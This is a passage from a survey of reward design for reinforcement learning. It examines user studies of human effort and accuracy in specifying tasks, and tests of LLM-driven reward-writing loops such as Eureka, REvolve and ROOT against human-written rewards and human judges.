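A score shows a designer only that something is wrong, and several participants in the 2025 study wanted to know what it was. Eight of the 11 liked the version with the plot best, and one said it showed exactly which trajectories disagreed. Other recent tools give more of this kind of detail, but researchers have mostly tested them on agents, not on rewards.

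*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) lets people describe a situation and watch what the agent does in it. Participants had to work out what triggered a fault in an agent. Those who used the tool did better than those who watched a video of selected highlights, and were less frustrated and more confident. Of six participants who changed their minds while using the tool, four ended with a better answer and none with a worse one. A designer could use it to check whether an agent stays at the water, but would still have to work out which reward weight caused it.

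That last step may be the hardest. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people had to identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They were right 34.9% of the time on average and 53.0% with the best kind of explanation, and their confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. Questionnaires about how helpful a tool feels would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to judge design tools by the rewards people produce with them.

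Feedback on individual features would address the problem more directly. The explanations in *Robots That Know What to Ask* and *Asking Smarter Questions* name the faulty feature, but participants respond with demonstrations or comparisons and never edit the weights. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* proposes calculating alignment for each feature as future work. This might have shown the designer who finished at 0.42 that the distance weight had the wrong sign.

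## Experiments that compare rewards with other ways of stating a task

The tools in the previous section help people set the numbers in a reward function. People can also state a task by listing the facts they want to be true at the end, showing a robot what to do, choosing between two movements, or explaining the task in conversation. If one of these takes less effort and leads to equally good behaviour, there is less reason to tune rewards by hand.

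### Goals and rewards in three robot tasks

In 2025, Rani and colleagues compared rewards with goals. A goal is a list of facts that should be true when the robot finishes, such as "the suitcase is at the drop-off point", and the robot looks for the shortest sequence of actions that makes them all true. They used three simulated tasks: moving a suitcase around a workspace, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a car that also has to charge its battery. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions, and every action had a predictable effect.

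To state a reward, participants filled in a table with a cell for every combination of a fact and an action. When the robot takes an action, its reward is the sum of that action's cells for all the facts that are true at the time. One action is to exit the task, so entering 50 in the cell for "holding the suitcase" and "exit" gives the robot 50 points for exiting while holding the suitcase.

Fifteen people watched videos of the wanted behaviour and stated each task as a goal and as a reward, which gave 45 of each. The researchers compared the goals with a correct list and checked the rewards by value iteration, as Booth and colleagues had done. They then ran two follow-ups with new participants. The first used clearer videos, and the second used only the suitcase task and asked for one score per fact, with no actions in the table.

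| Version | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards | Time per goal | Time per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% | 82 | 149 |
| Clearer videos | 5 | 73% | 67% | 93 | 167 |
| Scores for facts only | 15 | 67% | 67% | 84 | 120 |

The paper never states the unit of time. It must be seconds, because three rewards at 149 minutes each would take a full working day.

### Facts that stop being true

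Rani and colleagues had expected people to do better with goals. Most of the wrong goals in the main study included a fact that was true partway through the video but false at the end. For example, a participant would list "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot later puts it down. If the participant also listed the suitcase as being at the drop-off point, no plan could satisfy both. These participants were describing the steps of the task, which the goal format does not allow.

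The reward table leaves more room for error, because points for picking up the suitcase can coexist with points for delivering it. But points for holding the suitcase can still keep the robot from delivering it. If the robot earns 10 points for every move it makes while holding it, and γ is 0.9, carrying it forever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 points, so the robot would never deliver it for a reward of 50.

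The clearer videos highlighted facts as they became false. The share of correct goals rose from 18% to 73%, which moved goals from far behind rewards to slightly ahead. The low score in the main study therefore had more to do with what participants noticed in the videos than with goals themselves. However, goals led by only one specification out of 15, and all 15 came from five people. Even if the answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±33 percentage points, so the follow-up can't show that the two methods are equally accurate.

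Rani and colleagues conclude from the second follow-up that including actions in the table helped people write rewards. Their figures give little support for this, since 67% of the rewards were correct without actions and 47% with them. The comparison doesn't establish that including actions hindered people either, because the two groups had different people and one group did only the suitcase task.

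### Saying too little or too much

A specification can produce the right behaviour and still be poorly written. It may be underspecified, which means that other behaviours would be just as good under it. A reward table full of zeros is the extreme case. Rani and colleagues call a specification overspecified if it picks out the wanted behaviour but a smaller one would have done so too. The size of a goal is its number of facts, and that of a reward is its number of non-zero cells. Adding "the robot's hand is empty" to a goal that already puts the suitcase on the floor would overspecify it.

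Underspecification is usually the more dangerous fault, because the robot may pick a behaviour that nobody wanted. Overspecification can rule out good solutions that the designer hadn't thought of. Of the 21 correct rewards in the main study, 16 were overspecified, four were underspecified and one was minimal, although the researchers had expected people to underspecify.

The scoring treated the two formats differently. An underspecified reward counted as correct, while a goal with a missing fact counted as incorrect. Without the four underspecified rewards, the share of correct rewards falls from 47% to 38%, which is still about twice the share for goals. Missing facts were rare among the wrong goals anyway. (The paper gives their share as 0.027%, presumably meaning one goal out of 37, or 2.7%.)

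Rewards can express more than goals can. For example, a reward can make a robot take a scenic detour, which no goal can do because a robot with a goal takes the shortest plan. Rani and colleagues also argue that any correct goal converts directly into a correct reward, by giving points for each goal fact when the robot exits, but this can fail because the points add up. Suppose a goal has two facts worth 10 points each and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A robot that has achieved one fact can exit now for 10 points. If the second fact takes seven more steps, staying to achieve it is worth only 20 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 9.6 points, so the robot exits without achieving it.

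### The same accuracy for more work

Rewards took more work to write than goals, even where accuracy was the same. In the main study, participants rated the mental demand of writing a reward at 12.7 out of 20, against 9.4 for a goal. This rating appears in the main text as cognitive load, but mental demand is only one of the six NASA-TLX scales. The average of all six is about 10.4 for rewards and 8.1 for goals, assuming that a high rating on the performance scale means participants thought they had done well. Thirteen of the 15 participants found goals easier to specify.

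Participants probably spent some of the extra time filling in the reward table, which had 24 to 35 cells, while stating a goal required choosing from six or seven facts. When the second follow-up cut the table to one score per fact, the extra time for rewards fell from 67 seconds to 36, and the difference on the effort scale was no longer significant. A better form might reduce the gap further.

Dividing the average time by the share of correct answers combines the two measures. In the main study, this gives about 460 seconds per correct goal and 320 per correct reward. With the clearer videos, it gives about 130 and 250. Changing the videos thus reversed which method looked more efficient. The calculation ignores the harm a wrong specification can do if nobody notices it, and participants may well have missed their errors. In the study where 82% of their goals were wrong, they rated their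 own performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards.

Another 15 people did the reverse task, in which they saw a goal or a reward and picked the matching video from three. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear. Rani and colleagues report no significant difference in workload, but this again refers only to mental demand. Participants rated rewards slightly higher on the effort scale (6.8 against 5.8, p = .048), though this difference would not be significant after correcting for testing several scales.

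### Showing a robot what to do

People who find numbers awkward may find it easier to show a robot the task, but even that can be difficult with a real robot arm. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had 15 people teach an arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low. Participants steered the arm from a keyboard, giving five demonstrations with one method. With the other, DemPref, they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 questions about which movement they preferred. Both methods inferred the weights of a reward whose features the researchers had already chosen.

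Participants judged quality themselves, from three movements by the real arm in a setting different from the one used in training. They judged the DemPref arm better at the task (p = .02) and preferred that system. Some arms trained only on demonstrations never reached for the target. The inferred reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, which did no harm in training but mattered when the block was closer to the robot.

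The study measured effort mainly by asking participants how easy the training had been. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the methods (p = .297), although many participants had struggled with the keyboard. Several complained about waiting, because the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question. For 15 questions, that meant about 11 minutes of waiting in a process that took around half an hour of human time. The researchers had chosen five demonstrations and 15 questions because, with a simulated teacher, both led to about equally good learning. This equalises the information an ideal teacher gives, but real teachers may still spend more time on one method than the other.

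Steering problems can also lead a robot to infer the wrong reward. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a person who wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't steer it well enough to avoid spilling most of the coffee. A robot that assumes people can demonstrate any movement will conclude that the person wanted to spill it. They recommend that the robot compare the demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, nearly all of which would have spilled more. In their analysis, a robot that underestimates the person's skill at worst learns nothing, while one that overestimates it can become certain of the wrong reward.

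### Choosing between movements

Choosing between two movements requires no steering, but each answer provides little information. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), an early method needed over 5,500 labels to train a policy for an Atari video game. That is about six hours of work at four seconds per label, or 46 hours at 30 seconds. The paper also notes that most research on learning from preferences in robotics avoids this work by generating the answers from a known reward function instead of asking a person.

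Methods that start from a few known features need far fewer answers. The 2026 study of *CRED* measured effort with NASA-TLX and quality as correlation with a known reward. On the tabletop task, six choices with CRED gave a median correlation of 0.97, while two other ways of choosing the questions reached 0.75 and 0.51. The number of answers is therefore a poor measure of effort unless one also knows how much the researchers had built into the method.

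Preferences computed from a known reward function may also differ from human ones. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot with each clip's total reward displayed above it. The researchers intended the number only as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. A study that uses a reward function in place of people can't capture these disagreements or the human effort.

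### Explaining the task in conversation

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system that asks people what behaviour they want. It first shows a few varied examples of behaviour, and the person explains what is good or bad about each. A language model then proposes features the person may be using and suggests others to consider. After the person replies, the system shows and asks about the example it classifies with the least certainty. A language model then takes the whole conversation as input and serves as the reward function, labelling each new trajectory as acceptable or not.

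In the first study, 21 people explained what it means for a simulated apple picker to behave respectfully towards others. In the second, nine people said what a self-driving car should do when somebody will be harmed whatever it does. Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios. The researchers trained a small neural network on 30 of each person's labels and used the other 20 to test both methods.

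| Method | Respectful picker: time | Accuracy | Car dilemmas: time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 16 min | 68% | 18 min | 65% |
| 30 labels | about 8 min | 59% | about 7 min | 79% |

The times for 30 labels are scaled down from the 12 to 14 minutes that people took to label all 50. Blair and colleagues call their method more sample-efficient, which is true of the first study, where a conversation covered only four examples. But each example took far longer to discuss than to label. The conversation gave better results in that study, but it took 16 minutes, twice as long as labelling, and it is unclear which method would have done better if people had spent the full 16 minutes labelling. In the second study, labelling gave much better results in less than half the time.

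The reflective questions seemed to help. Without them, accuracy was 59% in the first study and 53% in the second. The researchers used GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025, and a current model would probably infer more from the same conversation.

Participants provided the labels used as the standard after the conversation, and several said it had changed their idea of respect. The system may therefore have shifted people's wishes towards features it had suggested, which would make its predictions look more accurate. But people who had never thought about respectful apple picking may have had no settled view to measure beforehand. Having half of the participants label before the conversation would show how much it changed the labels.

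### What people believe and what they are asked

Two studies from 2026 examine how the circumstances in which people give feedback affect it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ambiguity in the comparisons used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching a marker five moves away. In one clip, it drives three moves away from the marker and picks up a coin, scoring −2. In the other, it drives three moves towards the marker, scoring −3. Someone who counts the points in each clip prefers the first, but someone who judges the decisions prefers the second, because it leaves the vehicle two moves from the marker instead of eight.

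A learning algorithm has to assume that people judge a clip either by the points it earns or by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. The researchers taught everyone the same reward and then tried to shift how people applied it. Displaying either number moved people's choices towards that standard (p < .01), even though nobody told them to use the number. A displayed total, like the one in *Residual Reward Models*, may therefore influence people's choices even when there is no tie to break.

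The wording of the question mattered less. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which one people preferred, shifted the answers slightly towards counting points (p < .05). Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect, though each group had only nine people.

Training people to apply one standard worked well when they then gave feedback on the same kind of task. On a new task, people trained to count points still did so, but training people to judge decisions had no measurable effect. Those trained to judge decisions also reported more trouble focusing, and the researchers suspect that the calculation had tired them. The researchers measured the quality of a reward learned from people's answers by how often it produced nearly optimal behaviour. Training usually improved quality, but training people to count points made the learned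 rewards worse on the original task, even though people's answers fitted the standard better.

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial that varied what 211 people believed about the robot's world. They helped to plan routes for a character who had to fetch a cookie without falling into holes. Half of them read that the ground was stable, and half that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants compared routes, corrected them and stopped them partway, but never saw the character move.

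Both groups had the same wish, yet their feedback differed by about one standard deviation. People's ratings of how likely a slip was accounted for between a third and just over half of this difference. The rest may partly reflect people doing what they thought the instructions called for. The pattern held for all three kinds of feedback. A robot with the information that the ground is stable would wrongly infer that the person likes long routes if it modeled the person as having the same information.

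A written reward can keep what the designer wants separate from what the designer believes about the environment. For example, a penalty of 100 for falling into a hole is right on both ice and grass, and the planner calculates how close to the edge it can safely go. But a designer who believes the ground is slippery might well penalise walking near the edge instead, and the reward would then depend on that belief.

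Shaheen and colleagues recorded how long each activity took. Stopping routes took longest, at 5.4 minutes on average, and a final round of demonstrations was quickest, at 2.7 minutes. By that round participants had practised, and they only had to click on squares to demonstrate a route. Demonstrating a task by steering a robot arm from a keyboard is far harder, so a ranking of feedback types by effort on one interface may not hold for another.

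### Equal time for both methods

No study appears to have given people equal time to write a reward by hand and to teach the same task by demonstration, comparison or conversation. Rani and colleagues timed handwritten rewards, but compared them with goals and let people take as long as they liked. The studies by Palan and colleagues and by Blair and colleagues had no handwritten reward. In the Lunar Lander study of *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, even the people who tuned rewards by hand had an expert's labels to work from.

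The closest comparisons come from older work on robot vehicles. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009), in *Applied Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Natural Terrain*, taught an off-road vehicle called Crusher from examples of good driving and examined how much this reduced the designer's work. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (2012), by the same researchers, compares demonstrations directly with hand tuning, in simulation and on a real vehicle, and reports that demonstrations produced better driving with less expert interaction. The researchers were testing their own method, and the result also depends on how skilled the person tuning by hand was and how quickly they could try each change. If the result still holds generally, an equal-time experiment is unnecessary, because demonstration gives better driving and takes less of the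 expert's time.

Collecting demonstrations can also take a lot of work. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) learned a cost function from more than 25,000 demonstrations, taken from over 120 kilometres of driving in pedestrian areas. It performed better than a carefully handmade cost function. At 5 kilometres per hour, that distance takes at least 24 hours to drive. The method also learned the features from raw sensor data, so the designer didn't have to specify them.

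A fair experiment would be hard to set up, because the standard of quality can favour one method. People giving demonstrations only have to copy the target movement if researchers show it to them, and the same is true of people writing a reward if they have been taught its numbers, as in the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Researchers could avoid both problems by using a task metric, such as the number of steps on which the Hungry-Thirsty agent isn't hungry. Each participant could spend half an hour either writing rewards or giving feedback, and the researchers could score the resulting agents on layouts nobody had seen. They would still have to decide whether the half hour includes time spent waiting for questions to be generated. If it does, and each question takes 45 seconds to generate, participants could make fewer than 40 comparisons.

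## Tests of reward functions written by language models

A language model can do the trial and error for the designer. The designer describes the task in a sentence or two, and a program writes reward functions, trains a policy on each one and revises the best. This might cut the designer's work from days to minutes, but someone still has to check whether the robot does what it should.

### The automated loop

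Most of these programs follow the same steps, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh published in October 2026:

1. A language model receives the task description and information about the simulation, often its source code. It writes several candidate rewards as short Python functions.
2. The program checks that each function runs. Some programs also try to discard poor rewards before training. One called CARD rejects a reward that doesn't score earlier successes above earlier failures.
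3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining reward.
4. The program scores the policies, either with a task metric or by having a second model judge videos of them.
5. The program keeps the best reward, or several good ones, and gives the language model a summary of the results. The model writes a revised set, and the loop starts again.

In one round with a simulated arm that had to press a button, the model wrote eight reward functions. The best policy trained on them pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst never did. The program kept the best reward function and showed the model how that function's terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training.

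Step 4 needs a standard, as the experiments with people did. Researchers can test the loop on benchmarks without deciding what they want, because benchmarks usually come with a task metric. But a designer with a new task has to write a metric or trust a judge.

### Eureka and the human rewards it beat

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the program that many later ones build on. The language model GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards per round for five rounds. The researchers ran this search five times for each task, so the program could try up to 400 rewards per task. The people Booth and colleagues observed tried about four rewards in an hour.

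The tests covered 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot, including walking robots and pairs of robotic hands. According to the abstract, Eureka's rewards outperformed expert human ones on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of them. The results section describes these as wins or draws, so the share of clear wins may be smaller.

The abstract also gives an average improvement of 52%, which comes from this score:

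score = (result with Eureka's reward − result with the plain metric) / |result with the human reward − result with the plain metric|

The "plain metric" result comes from an agent that trains directly on the task metric. If that agent reaches 2 on the metric, an agent trained with the human reward reaches 6, and one trained with Eureka's reward reaches 8, the score is (8 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1.5, a 50% improvement over the human reward. If the human reward had led to only 2.5, the score would be 12, although Eureka's result is the same. The researchers therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

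The human rewards came with the benchmarks. Active reinforcement learning researchers had written them and designed the tasks, but the Eureka paper doesn't report how many hours they spent or how many revisions they made. The researchers may have stopped as soon as an agent learned the task, since nobody had asked them to get the highest possible score. The result therefore shows that a search through hundreds of rewards can beat the one an expert published, but not how much work the search would save or what the expert could have done with the same number of training runs.

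The human rewards had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to work well with them. A reward's performance can depend a lot on such settings, which makes Eureka's wins more impressive.

The choice of metric probably had the opposite effect. The humanoid was scored on forward speed, but a person who wants a robot to run usually wants it to run safely too. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the automatic summary with a person's typed comments in everyday language. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower than the one with the best score, but a large majority of 20 students preferred it.

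On a selection of the two-handed tasks, the paper also tested starting the search from the human reward instead of from nothing. The resulting rewards did better than both the human rewards and those from the usual search. The paper suggests that people generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

### An expert in the same loop

A comparison is fairer when a person and a model get the same number of tries. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) compared them this way in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, using a racing game at Electronic Arts. OpenAI's o3 model and one human expert each set the weights of a reward with fixed features. After each round of training, both received the same written statistics, such as average speed and how often the car left the road. The table shows how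 often the car completed its lap.

| Round | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The model was far ahead of the expert after one revision, but the expert had overtaken it by the second. The expert's last change then ruined the reward. A designer would go back to the weights from round 4, so the comparison should use each side's best result rather than its last, and the expert's best was better. If there had been time for only one revision, the model would have been the better choice.

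One expert and one search by the model are too few to show which is better in general. The expert also couldn't watch the car, although watching the agent was the most common way to judge a reward in the survey by Booth and colleagues. The study counts rounds but doesn't measure the expert's time, so it can't show how much work the model would have saved.

### Fourteen methods in one program

Since Eureka, researchers have proposed many changes to its loop, and each paper tends to use its own language model, learning algorithm and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View* therefore describes 14 methods as settings of a single program and tests six of them on 21 tasks, with the same language model writing every reward. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, while CARD trained four.

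REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions and combines good ones, did best on three of the four benchmarks. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than one would expect given that it had a tenth of the training.

REvolve's original version ranks reward functions by asking people which of two videos they prefer. The 2026 comparison used an automated version that ranks them by benchmark score, so that version's success does not show whether collecting human preferences is worth the effort.

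The researchers also switched 30 design choices on and off, using three of the methods and nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward, instead of at the end;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- ranking rewards by how often the policy succeeded at the task;
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation.

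With 30 tests, about one useless choice would look helpful by chance, so one of the four may be a fluke. Most of the other ideas, including many of the researchers' own, had small or uncertain effects. For example, it made little difference whether the program tried more rewards in early rounds or in later ones.

Combining a few simple choices worked better. The researchers tried 24 configurations and settled on ERA-U, which ranks rewards by a model's judgement of videos. They then made ERA-S by changing only the ranking signal, to the benchmark's metric. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, with or without the tasks used for development. ERA-U's result is more useful to designers, because a new task rarely comes with a ready-made metric.

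Later rounds improved the policies, but the best reward of each round stayed about as far from the benchmark's own human-written reward, measured by EPIC distance. Being closer to that reward didn't predict a better score. A reward can evidently be quite different from the expert's and still work, at least by the benchmark's standard.

### Two people watch the results

Two of the researchers checked that standard by watching 257 clips and rating each on a five-point scale for completion (whether the policy had achieved the task). For most clips they also rated naturalness (whether the policy had done it the way they expected). They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

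The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation measures how similarly the two rank the clips, with 1 meaning the same order.

| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (arm tasks such as opening a drawer) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
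| Assistax (an arm that helps a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters were more lenient than the benchmark because they saw an arm in a plausible position beside the patient but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right place. HumanoidBench was more lenient than the raters because it rewards staying upright and moving forward, even when nobody would call the movement walking. More careful judging might correct the second kind of mistake, but to correct the first, judges would need measurements that the video doesn't show.

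Contact force is one such measurement. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the Assistax benchmark's reward but at one point pushed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy did badly on Assistax's separate score for what patients prefer. A designer who had included that score in the search might have avoided the problem.

Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward (the one supplied with the benchmark), and the raters found all nine unnatural. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee natural movement. These results don't show that high scores caused the unnatural movement, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on this benchmark were the lowest possible. Across all the benchmarks, 15% of the clips with high completion ratings had very low naturalness ratings.

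The two raters' scores correlated more strongly for completion (0.83, on the 24 clips both rated) than for naturalness (0.54, on 17 clips). But they gave identical ratings more often for naturalness (53% of clips) than for completion (42%). Naturalness may be harder to agree on, but with so few clips, the difference in correlation could be chance.

A model that judged the same clips was about as close to the benchmark as the people were, except on the best policies, where its ratings were off by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such a judge may therefore be poor at distinguishing a good policy from a very good one. Human inspection also showed that the model had scored some clips even though the camera angle hid the important part of the task.

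### Four comments and a racing car

The Gran Turismo study that Ma, Subramanian and colleagues published in November 2025 used human feedback but limited how often a person had to give it. They described the goal as winning races while obeying the standard rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the program wrote ten reward functions and trained agents on five of them. Models compared the five agents and picked the best. One of the researchers then watched that agent and wrote a comment for the next round.

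The researchers compared their agents with GT Sophy, a racing agent that beats top human players. Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward function over time. The researchers called an agent valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They ran three versions of the search ten times each.

| Version | Rewards trained per round | Who comments | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
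|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round | 1 | a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human feedback | 5 | a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The comments clearly mattered, because a gap as large as 10 against 3 would appear only about three times in a thousand if they had made no difference. The first two versions used the same number of human comments, so comparing them isolates the effect of extra computing. The full system did better on both counts, but with only ten searches each, the difference could easily be luck.

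Beating GT Sophy in three of ten searches is a strong result for so little human input, especially since the language model, GPT-4o, was far weaker than current ones. The result applies to one car on one track. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues write that their system can replace "countless hours of expert reward design", but nobody seems to have measured how many hours people spent on either GT Sophy or the new system.

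The system's main weakness was choosing weights. When the researchers refitted the weights, nearly all the generated rewards could closely match the best one, so the model had usually found suitable terms. Eureka describes human designers similarly, saying they tend to know what matters but not how much. Refitting didn't solve everything, since one agent retrained on refitted weights finished in better positions but collided more often.

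Having the models choose the best agent saved the person a lot of watching. A four-lap race took 10 to 30 minutes, so watching one whole race in each round would take 40 minutes to two hours, and watching all five agents would take three to ten hours. The models judged only the first lap or three minutes, using video and data on speed and position. With video alone, their agreement with people fell from 74% to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

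The researchers also asked for two behaviours that nobody had trained in the game before, driving in reverse and drifting as much as possible. Judging by eye, they found that one search was enough for each. They had no metric for either behaviour and say they can't comment on how close to optimal the results are.

### Descriptions in, videos out

Other recent systems revise rewards without a person in the loop. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) noticed that Eureka's reward for delivering a package led a humanoid to throw it at the target. Eureka revises its rewards using only numbers, such as the success rate and the values of the reward's terms, which didn't show how the package got there. Their program, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and keeping contact with it, and has a model score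 each one from video. With this feedback, the humanoid pushed the package gently.

GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each finished policy on how well the behaviour followed the instruction. No person rated them. RDA uses a related model, GPT-5, to score videos during the search, so any errors the two models share would make RDA look better than it is. *A Bird's-Eye View* (2026) compared six published methods, including RDA, on HumanoidBench and found that none consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural.

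*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) used more varied judges. Its program also starts from a description alone, such as an instruction to crawl sideways like a crab. It keeps a record of every reward it has tried, what the robot did and a video model's assessment of the movement, so that it can return to an earlier reward when a revision makes things worse. The record seems to be important, because without it the average accuracy of the movements on three tasks fell from 51% to 11%.

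The researchers measured the robots' movements directly, had three models not used in the search rate the videos, and asked people which of two videos better matched the description. These measures sometimes disagreed. The model judges gave one competing system's trot an average of 3.94 out of 5, although its measured accuracy was 0%. The accuracy measure multiplies four components, so failing any one of them makes it zero. In the crab and spider tasks, people tended to prefer ROOT even though other systems matched the intended footstep pattern more accurately.

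ROOT won between 51% and 63% of the human comparisons, depending on the task, excluding answers in which people saw no clear difference. The low end is close to a coin toss. Sadikoglu and colleagues don't state the number of raters or judgements. With 100 judgements, 63% would be good evidence of a real preference, but with 30 it could easily be chance. They also pooled the competing systems, which could hide one that people preferred to ROOT.

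### The work that remains

*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists reduced human effort as the first benefit of having a language model write the reward function. The model takes over the coding and most of the tuning, but no published study appears to have timed people using one of these tools, so the size of the saving is unknown.

Describing the task takes more work than the short prompts suggest. ROOT's instruction for a canter states which of a four-legged robot's feet should land together and in what order, and a designer would have to know this to write it. Lee and colleagues had to write their own instructions for HumanoidBench because it had none, and *A Bird's-Eye View* reports mistakes in some of the task descriptions it used. In the Gran Turismo study, somebody also had to name and comment the simulation's variables clearly before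 the model could use them. Shi and Knox's framework also starts from a task description, but its last step sets the weights from comparisons, which a human expert may have to provide.

Some researchers count how often a person steps in. *ARM-FM* (2025) has language models write reward machines, which divide a task into stages and reward the agent for moving from one to the next. For one family of grid worlds, the models produced 1,000 reward machines with no human changes. In another task, the rewards were too rare for the agent to learn from, so a person advised the model to reward progress such as entering a new room. Giving that advice takes a few seconds, but finding out that the agent needs it can take much longer, and a count of interventions leaves that time out.

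The closest available timing for judging behaviour comes from Kharyal and colleagues, whose participants rated trajectories one at a time. Each person gave about 159 ratings for the robot arm in a session of about an hour, which included instructions, practice and questionnaires, so each rating took at most 23 seconds on average. At that speed, rating one clip from each of the 80 policies in a single Eureka search would take about half an hour. This would be manageable for short arm movements, but not for races that last up to 30 minutes.

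Slow training makes it hard to include a whole search in a user study. Each Eureka search took less than a day, but it ran on eight graphics processors. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar search to a language model's reasoning, and testing 50 rewards took about 40 hours. *RF-Agent* (2026), which explores a tree of possible revisions, lists the repeated training as a limitation of both its own method and Eureka.

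Training in Gran Turismo takes even longer. A full GT Sophy agent takes about ten days to train, and the agents in each search round trained for a fifth as long. Even with all the agents in a round training at once, the four rounds would take eight days and the final agent another ten. An 18-day laboratory session is impractical, but researchers could still record the minutes that people spend on each of the four comments. The ten searches with the full system needed at most 40 comments, few enough to time every one.
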